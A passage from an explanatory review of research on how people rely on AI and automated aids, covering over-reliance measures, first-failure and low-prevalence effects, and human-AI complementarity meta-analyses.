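| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
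| Right | Right | Right | 55 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In 15 cases, the person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. This is "appropriate" reliance under one definition and "over-reliance", though beneficial, under another. Comparing rates of over-reliance between papers therefore requires checking which definition each uses.

Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported final accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Eight reported agreement, and 8 reported switching. These figures probably make the field's measurement practices look better than they are, because Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. They also found that researchers had mostly studied tasks with a fixed right answer, and had hardly explored how to measure appropriate reliance on AI that generates text.

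### Conversations without a single answer

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a report may have no initial answer to compare with their final one, and partial use of a reply is hard to score. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two options who accepts the model's argument but not its recommendation. It is unclear whether this person has relied on the model. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer.

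Researchers can ask people how much they would rely on a system. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial tasks and records how willing participants said they were to use each for later decisions. This method suits almost any task, but it measures only people's intention to rely on a system.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring behaviour in finer detail. Researchers could calculate how much of the model's text remains in the final draft, track its influence from one turn of the conversation to the next, or record whether people open the sources it cites. Each of these measures needs interpretation. For example, a paragraph may be unchanged because the user never read it or because they checked every line and found nothing wrong.

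For tasks with no right answer, one proposal is to look at what happens to the user, if necessary weeks later. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This has the same problem as other definitions based on outcomes, since someone can take sensible career advice and still lose the job when the company fails.

A more controlled method is to plant errors in the chatbot's answers and see how many reach the finished work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 participants, who had 15 minutes for each task:

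- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking, and the over-reliance score was based on how much worse people did with its help.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article, for which the chatbot's account contained 11 errors.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices.

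In the summary and the trip plan, the score was the share of planted errors that remained at the end. This gives researchers a number for open-ended work, but someone who writes a short summary will repeat few errors even without noticing any. The score also doesn't measure under-reliance, because it doesn't record how much correct material people threw away.

Liu and colleagues also logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting to look for signs of over-reliance while people were still working. In the trip task, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they pasted. In the summary and trip tasks, people who relied less also tended to read the instructions closely before turning to the chatbot. These patterns are correlations, and Liu and colleagues say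 they have too little data to build a predictive model. A person short of time might paste a lot without trusting the text.

Over-reliance can look like careful use. In the survival task, a group of nine people with high over-reliance scores paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote questions to the chatbot. Some participants said they challenged it on points they doubted, and one reported that it "convinced me". Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors, so the experiment can't show how often this happens with a chatbot that admits a mistake when a user objects.

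## Experiments on automation and experiments on AI compared

The same aid can seem safe in one experiment and dangerous in another, depending on who takes part, what else they have to do and how often the aid fails. Human factors researchers and AI researchers usually make these choices differently, so some of the apparent differences between autopilots and AI may come from how the experiments were designed.

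### A space capsule and a plate of food

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automatic aid named the fault. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. Students could check the diagnosis first by opening displays of tank levels and gas flows. Meanwhile they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. The students practised for about four hours and had to pass a test before taking part, according to *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment.

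Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked online workers to judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Most of the workers saw a simulated AI's answer and an explanation with each photograph.

| | Space capsule | Plate of food |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 88 engineering students | 102 online workers |
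| Duration | Sessions on three days | 10 minutes on average |
| Pay | €70 | $5 |
| Other tasks at the same time | Two | None |
| Cases per person | 6 to 22 faults | 24 photographs |
| Wrong answers from the aid | One or two | Six |

Some human factors researchers test professionals, but often very few of them. In a 1977 experiment on detecting instrument errors, included in a review by the American research organisation MITRE, only two pilots flew the simulator. In AI research, novices took part in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

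### What each choice does to the result

People who know little about a task can't easily check the AI's answers, so they will probably follow it more than an expert would. Lai and colleagues point out that people do barely better than chance at some tasks that are popular with researchers, such as spotting fake reviews. Participants in those experiments have good reason to follow almost any competent AI, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a judge or a doctor would treat one.

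Short sessions have the opposite effect, because complacency takes time to develop. Even a three-day experiment may be too short. Manzey and colleagues warn that they compressed into a few hours what takes months or years at work, and may have underestimated how much skill people lose.

In the food task, the AI's answer appears beside each photograph and the participant has to respond to it. This reminds participants to check the answer, and they have time to do so because they have no other work. In the capsule task, other work competes for attention, as it did when people missed failures in the 1993 monitoring experiment. Experiments made up of separate judgements therefore probably understate how much people miss when an aid gives no alert. Someone who answers email while an AI agent runs is in a situation closer to the capsule task than to the food task.

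Participants face low stakes in both kinds of experiment. Lai and colleagues found that most AI experiments concern serious matters such as crime and medicine, but a participant who misjudges a defendant doesn't affect what happens to that defendant. Researchers use pay as a substitute for real consequences, hoping that participants will, as *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) puts it, "emulate the real-world motivations" of the people whose role they play. A flat fee doesn't do this well and probably exaggerates over-reliance, because the quickest way to earn it is to accept every answer the system gives. Paying for accuracy can help, but Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) found in *When Thinking Pays Off* that badly designed incentives can distort behaviour and make decisions worse.

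People often get feedback faster in the laboratory than at work. The capsule's warning light turned green after a correct repair and stayed red after a wrong one, while a loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Fast feedback lets people discover an aid's weaknesses early, so they probably judge when to rely on it better in the laboratory than they would at work. Without feedback, people who can't recognise an aid's error have no reason to trust it less afterwards.

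Most AI experiments ask for the participant's own answer before showing the AI's, as the formulas for reliance require. The students in the capsule experiment saw the diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. People who commit to an answer have thought about the case and may want to defend what they said, so answering first probably reduces over-reliance and increases under-reliance. This may partly explain why Berger and colleagues found people too reluctant to take an AI's advice, while studies of cockpits and control rooms often found them too willing. The evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did best when they decided first, but Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy.

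Researchers make many of these choices for convenience. Lai and colleagues found that researchers pick tasks that already have a dataset. There are many papers on re-arrest and few on hiring, although the use of AI in hiring worries the public. In 11 of the papers they surveyed, the experimenters made up the AI's output.

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* that research on human-computer interaction has largely failed to reproduce realistic decisions. Their review covers 56 studies, according to CHI 2026 map, a website that assesses papers from the conference where the review appeared. They acknowledge that they may have missed some studies and that theirs is only one of several ways to sort them.

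### The first failure

People tend to handle an aid's first failure worse than later ones. Human factors researchers call this the first-failure effect, though some use the term more broadly. *Learning From the Slips of Others* defines it as the first failure's strong influence on how people deal with the system afterwards.

The capsule experiment tested both ideas. Manzey and colleagues divided the students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave each group either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The experimenters had told all the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis.

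Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, nine (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had already seen it fail once. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference, but only 11 students made the error, which may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

After the early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high throughout. They opened 97.4% of the displays they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure.

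An experiment with frequent errors can't show this effect. In the food experiments, the AI's six errors came at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so participants could see it fail within the first couple of minutes. Suppose that people follow 20.4% of first errors and 4.5% of later ones. The average over six errors is then

$$\frac{20.4 + 5 \times 4.5}{6} \approx 7.2\%$$

which is about a third of the rate for first errors. Yet a first error may be the only one that the user of a very reliable aid meets for months.

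This calculation assumes that people notice each error, and in the food experiment they often didn't. Participants who saw explanations gave the wrong answer to between 37% and 52% of the questions that the AI got wrong, depending on the kind of explanation. That is far more than 20.4%, despite their many chances to see the AI fail. But the capsule students had accurate displays and hours of training, while the online workers had a photograph and their own knowledge of food, so a direct comparison of the two rates would reflect differences between the tasks more than differences between the aids.

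How the aid fails also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people managed a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either gave wrong advice or disappeared. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid, which mainly slowed people down. Language models usually give an answer even when they don't have a good one, so they tend to fail in the more harmful way.

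The capsule experiment also offers some evidence on whether people can look at the right gauge without taking it in, as Parasuraman and Manzey had suggested. The experimenters stopped the simulation straight after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Six of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the displays they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly report what the displays showed. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble. These results are consistent with inattention, although the students could also have read the display properly and misremembered it, like the pilots who recalled readings that had never appeared.

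Researchers disagree about whether an early or a late failure damages trust more. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving study, describes two earlier experiments that reached opposite conclusions. It also describes a suggestion that the results conflict because of the experiments' methods. One experiment measured trust only after the session ended, when a late failure would still have been fresh in people's minds.

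### Rare targets

People searching for a tumour or a weapon are more likely to miss it when such targets are rare, even when no machine is involved. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's team, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and that it has proved hard to reduce.

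Targets are much more common in most laboratory searches than in cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, while a standard search experiment has a target in 50% or even 100% of trials.

People miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they see them less well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this stricter standard as a consistent finding. In signal detection terms, $d'$ stays about the same while $c$ rises, where a positive $c$ here means leaning towards "nothing there". Suppose a radiologist catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy scans, which gives a $d'$ of 2.1. With the same $d'$ and a stricter standard, she might catch 65% and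 wrongly flag 4%.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. Mind wandering and a stricter standard could both contribute, but they call for different remedies.

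Feedback can make the problem worse. When the experimenter repeatedly confirms that there was nothing to find, people become more inclined to say so the next time. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which rarity had its usual effect only when participants got feedback. An experiment on finding abnormal blood cells gave the same result for novices and experts. Feedback can also have the opposite effect. When researchers exaggerated how many cancers participants were missing in a mammogram task, participants began to report too many.

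Experiments on AI advice in which half the cases contain a target will therefore overstate how well unaided people would perform at work. These experiments can hide part of the benefit of a good aid. They can also hide a drawback, which is that most of the aid's alarms are false when targets are rare.

Errors in a good AI's output are also rare targets. The search experiments did not test people checking an AI's work, but if the effect carries over, a person reviewing code in which one change in a hundred has a serious bug will miss a larger share of the bugs than they would in a test where half the changes have one.

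### Predicting, liking and deciding

Some researchers test an explanation by asking people to predict the AI's answer, assuming that anyone who can do this understands the AI. Others ask people which explanation they like or trust. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the results from either method predict how well people make decisions with the AI's help.

The food task used two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could expose an error, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

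In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, described earlier, people made their own decision, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
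| Accuracy when the AI went wrong, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI went wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs than with the ingredients, but only their real decisions showed this. A researcher who relied on the prediction task would conclude that people prefer the photographs but are equally accurate with either. Asking people for their preference after real decisions would lead the researcher to choose the ingredients instead.

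The advantage appeared only when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Each person also saw only three AI errors with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They think the prediction task misleads because nobody can do it without studying the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the answer. A small follow-up supports this: when 11 people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them think harder about the explanations, but they were also mostly graduate students in a laboratory, so thinking aloud was not the only difference.

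### The case for simple online studies

Each participant can experience a first failure only once, so studying first failures takes many people. An experiment needs roughly 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 5%. Paying two such groups at the capsule experiment's rate of €70 per person would cost €10,500. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 113 people at $5 each, or $565 in total. At such prices, researchers can also afford to repeat an experiment before publishing it.

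Online studies also give researchers a lot of control. Lai and colleagues point out that experimenters can set a simulated AI's accuracy and choose the kinds of error it makes, which no real product would allow. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used a preregistered, randomised online experiment to compare several ways of improving people's reliance on a language model. Most earlier studies had tested such methods separately, on different tasks, so nobody could tell which worked best.

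Simple studies are better at comparing designs than at estimating how often mistakes will go uncaught at work. Even a comparison can be wrong if the task changes what people pay attention to, as the prediction task did.

### AI models as participants

Some researchers would like to avoid even the $5 cost by using AI models in place of human participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 AI models adapted versions of five human studies on explanations. They tested whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people had, without expecting the scores themselves to match. They measured this with a correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

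The average was 0.65. The highest value, 0.76, was for a study of which explanations make people want to watch a recommended film, and the lowest, 0.51, was for one on whether people who had been refused a loan would be willing to take the suggested steps.

These averages are less impressive than they look, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and three of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so random guessing would score that well half the time. In the study of reliance on AI advice, 4 of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly. Nine others swapped two neighbouring conditions, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

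One failure came in another version of the reliance study, where the models were so accurate without advice that explanations could hardly help them. Another came in a study where participants used explanations to improve a machine-learning system. Two Claude models scored −0.5 there, but people's results differed so little between conditions that any ranking could easily change.

Kenny and colleagues see the method as a supplement to tests on people. It could be a cheap way to drop weak explanations before a real experiment. None of the five studies involved a long period of monitoring, a competing task or a first failure after weeks of reliable operation, so there is no evidence yet that a model can stand in for a bored or busy person.

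### A design that combines the two

A good experiment would combine rare failures and competing tasks with a large online sample. An insurer, for example, could use one to find out whether its clerks would catch a mistake by an AI that summarises claims.

The researchers recruit several hundred people online and train them until they pass a test. Over several sessions, participants process claims while also answering messages. The AI is right about every claim except one, which comes at a different point for each person. Participants can open the original documents with one click, and the software records who does. They lose much more pay for accepting a mistake than for taking time to check, and they get feedback no sooner than a clerk would on the job.

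A randomly chosen group handles the same claims without the AI. Their error rate on the critical claim is the baseline, so participants who use the AI don't have to answer before seeing its summary. The main result is how many more people get that claim wrong with the AI than without it, and trust ratings are a secondary result.

Working clerks then need a separate test. Experts will take part in an experiment if the task interests them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents in 24 question-answering matches and chose when to use the agents. For ordinary work, *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes planting wrong AI advice to see whether people notice. The insurer would have to intercept the planted mistake before it affected a customer. It would also get only one clean measurement from each clerk, because a clerk who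 has caught an AI mistake will probably check more carefully afterwards.

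## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Many experiments compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. This comparison shows whether the AI helps people, but not whether people improve on what the AI would do alone.

### Two standards for success

*Augmentation* means that a person does better with the AI than without it. *Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In the earlier example, the imaginary person judging 100 hotel reviews scored 65 alone and 76 with help from an AI that scored 80, so there was augmentation but not complementarity.

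*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats augmentation, where a person does better with an AI than alone, as a minimum, because anyone whose AI is more accurate than they are can achieve it by accepting every answer. The person then contributes nothing, and the only reasons to involve them are legal or ethical.

Augmentation is the right standard when a person has to decide anyway. A court that won't let software sentence anyone must choose between a judge with the software and a judge without it, and the software's score alone can't show which is better. Complementarity is the right standard for an organisation that could give the whole job to either people or the AI, such as a company that sorts customers' emails. If its staff and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, the company is paying for work that lowers the quality of the results.

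### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested both standards in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 comparisons in total.

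To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

To test for complementarity, researchers compare the pair with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size (g) of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below that baseline.

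| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

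AI usually helped people a good deal, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair did better than either alone where people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Part of this reversal comes from the baseline, which is whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Where people did better, the baseline was people alone, so the 0.46 also measures how much the AI helped them. Where the AI did better, it helped people more (0.74), but they still did worse than the AI alone.

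Two tasks from a single paper show the same pattern. The participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and had an AI that was right 73% of the time in both:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People gained 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, but only the bird result is complementarity. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The numbers fit that idea. If people's errors and the AI's errors were unrelated, people would have ended up with the right answer on about 86% of the bird photographs where only the person or only the AI was right at first, but on only about 60% of such reviews. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right on about 69% of those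 reviews.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit a partnership because they require both inspiration and routine filling-in, and the AI can do the routine part.

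In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect size (g) was 0.22, but they provided only four comparisons, so the true value could easily be negative.

Showing users an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on these features and more on how to divide the task between the person and the AI. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because averaging over very different explanations could hide some that help and others that harm.

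Results also varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and the analysis could not explain most of that variation. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions. The analysis left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where working together might matter most. There were signs that journals favour results in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be too high, but there were no such signs for complementarity.

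The most serious limit is that the search for studies ended in June 2023, a few months after GPT-4 appeared. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no average effect in either direction, which left open whether newer AI would do better.

### The update for generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) returned to the question but looked only at generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, repeating the process as new papers appear. The October 26, 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which overlap with the earlier set.

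The results were much the same. People did better with the AI than alone (g = 0.53), but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the second effect to −0.20, but it remains statistically significant.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons come from experiments that tested the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation, but not whether the AI would have done as well without the person. Research on generative AI has therefore produced far more evidence that AI improves people's work than evidence about whether people improve on what the AI does alone.

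Two findings differ from those of 2024. Pairs did better on both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in other ways.

An automated review can also miss papers or misread them. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent from another company's model family agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The second agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those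 of late 2026.

### Errors that differ

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if they make different errors, because neither can correct the other if they are wrong in all the same cases. There must also be some way to tell whose answer to take when they disagree.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much people and image-recognition programs differ in their errors. People and several programs labelled thousands of photographs blurred with noise. A statistical model then combined the labels and confidence of two people, two programs, or one of each.

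The model estimates the correlation between two judges' confidence in the possible labels. It was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs, and only about 0.4 between a person and a program. Even when a person and a program were similarly accurate, different images were hard for each.

If $a_H$ and $a_M$ stand for how clearly the person and the machine tell the right label from the wrong ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the accuracy of the best possible combination rises with

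$$r = \sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

(This version assumes that both are equally noisy.) Here is what the formula gives for a person of ability 1, with a correlation of 0.4 for mixed pairs and 0.7 for the others:

| | Machine of equal ability (1) | Stronger machine (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One machine | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Two people | 1.08 | 1.08 |
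| Two machines | 1.08 | 1.63 |
| Person and machine | 1.20 | 1.56 |

When a person and a machine are equally able, pairing them clearly works better than pairing two people or two machines. When the machine is stronger, adding a person still helps, but adding a second machine helps more. Steyvers and colleagues count a result as complementarity only if the mixed pair beats both two people and two machines, a harder test than the usual one. The test makes sense for an employer, because adding a second AI is often cheaper than adding a person.

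Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give two reasons why a person and an AI make different errors. They may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the AI has only the scan. Or they may have the same information but differ in their ability to use it.

They also distinguish between two ways a pair can improve, by choosing the better of its two answers or by finding a new answer that neither had given. In their example, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and a person gets 15 wrong. The person is right in 8 of the AI's 13 errors, so always choosing the correct answer when either has it would leave 5 errors. Correcting those 5 would require new answers. Suppose the pair corrects 3 of the 8 and 3 of the 5, but gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. It ends with 13 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 9 errors, which is better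 than either alone but well short of what was possible.

Their first experiment tested information. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. Everyone saw the address, the size and the number of rooms, as did the AI, but only some participants also saw a photograph. The table gives the average error:

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
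|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Together | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The pair clearly beat the AI only when the person had the photograph. Without it, the $3,000 difference could be due to chance.

The second experiment tested ability. Participants labelled 15 noisy images with one of two AIs. The researchers had trained one of the AIs to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI alone got 26.7% of the images wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. People got 24.7% wrong with the ordinary AI and 14.6% wrong with the specially trained one.

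Changing which errors the AI makes produced a large gain, but the researchers chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them. On the full test set, the specially trained AI got 33.8% wrong and the ordinary one 26.7%. A developer who wants an AI that complements its users may have to accept one that is less accurate on its own, which is hard to justify if the company sells its product on accuracy.

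### Knowing whose answer to take

Participants in the image experiment also chose better with the specially trained AI. When they could correct the AI, they did so 89% of the time, compared with 58% with the ordinary AI. A likely reason is that people can tell when an image is unclear to them. If the AI is strong on those images, following it when unsure is a good rule.

A formula can make the choice instead. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes. The formula multiplies each judge's vote, human or machine, by the judge's confidence and by a weight learned from past cases, then picks the option with the higher total.

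In one experiment, neuroscientists and language models read two versions of a study's abstract and picked the one with the real results. A formula then combined their answers, taking into account how confident each was. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of models, and an expert with one model beat two models. People and models were both right more often when they were more confident, so confidence was a useful guide to whose answer to take. When the formula ignored confidence, teams with an expert no longer reliably did better.

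This is good evidence that weaker judges can contribute. It also suggests that the meta-analyses found losses because people who make the final choice themselves often fail to use information that a formula could. But Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were only a little better than the experts, because experts may have nothing to add to a much better model. Their models, from the Llama 2 family, were also old by the time the paper appeared.

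In the quiz matches of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right when the AI and the players disagreed. Teams of players and AI still did better than either alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither had given at first. The organisers had written the questions so that each side's strengths would cover the other's weaknesses, which favoured this outcome.

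### Conversation instead of advice

Most experiments on AI advice show people a finished answer, but chatbot users can ask follow-up questions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16.

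People improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same method to data from Bansal's 2021 experiments, in which people saw fixed advice. In that data, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

Conversation may therefore let people and AI complement each other in a way that advice doesn't, although the two datasets also differ in their tasks and models. A model may also fail a question when asked directly but succeed after a user breaks the question into steps. The gain on "unsolvable" questions may therefore be partly due to the test of the model alone underestimating its ability.

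Skill at working with the AI only partly overlapped with skill at answering the questions alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's skill with the AI was unrelated to their skill alone. People whose messages took account of what the AI might know or misunderstand did better with it, but no better alone. An employer who chooses staff by how well they do a job unaided may therefore miss some who would do it best with AI.

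### Whether people can foresee the AI's errors

Someone who works with an AI for a while forms a mental model of it, a set of beliefs about what it knows and where it goes wrong. If those beliefs are accurate, the person knows which answers to check.

Quiz players who could mute an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly used the option fairly well. Eight of nine teams scored more points by muting the AI than they would have by leaving it on. They captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after wrong answers had already lost them points.

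An update to an AI can make what people know about it out of date. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 research by Gagan Bansal's team, which showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the human-AI team less accurate, because people over-rely on the AI.

Suppose an AI reads 80 printed invoices and 20 handwritten ones, and gets every printed one right and every handwritten one wrong. The clerk knows this, so she reads the handwritten ones herself and gets 18 right. Together they get 98 right. The company then installs a new AI that gets 72 of the printed invoices and 18 of the handwritten ones right, which raises the AI's own score from 80 to 90. But the clerk still accepts all its printed readings and reads the handwritten invoices herself, so the combined total falls to 72 + 18 = 90. A developer who reports only the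 AI's overall accuracy would call this an improvement. To detect the harm, the developer would have to count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Language models make it harder to predict when AI will help, because their abilities are uneven. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a "jagged frontier" in a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 did better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, but were less likely to reach the right answer on a task the researchers had chosen to lie just outside them. The tasks looked similarly difficult, so the consultants had little warning.

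Models have since improved enormously, but the unevenness remains. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. They compared how often a model is right on a single try with how often it would be right on all 16 tries in a family, four for each variant:

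| Model | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |

A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors spread at random, would get all sixteen answers right in only about 61% of families. The best models did much better because many of their errors fell repeatedly on the same question.

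Even errors that repeat are hard to predict from a model's answers to similar questions. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had errors on just one of the four variants. A user who has seen a model answer three versions correctly has little reason to doubt its answer to the fourth.

People and models also did badly on different types of question. Across 19 types, models tended to do worse on those that people did better on (a correlation of −0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made some model fail, so their results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

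These results are promising for the first condition for complementarity, because the errors differ a great deal. They are discouraging for the second. A user can learn broad rules, such as checking anything that involves a picture, since visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, but can't easily tell which picture the model has misread. That may not matter if checking takes only a glance, but it matters much more when the AI has read 500 pictures and reports only a total.

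### Doctors and AI

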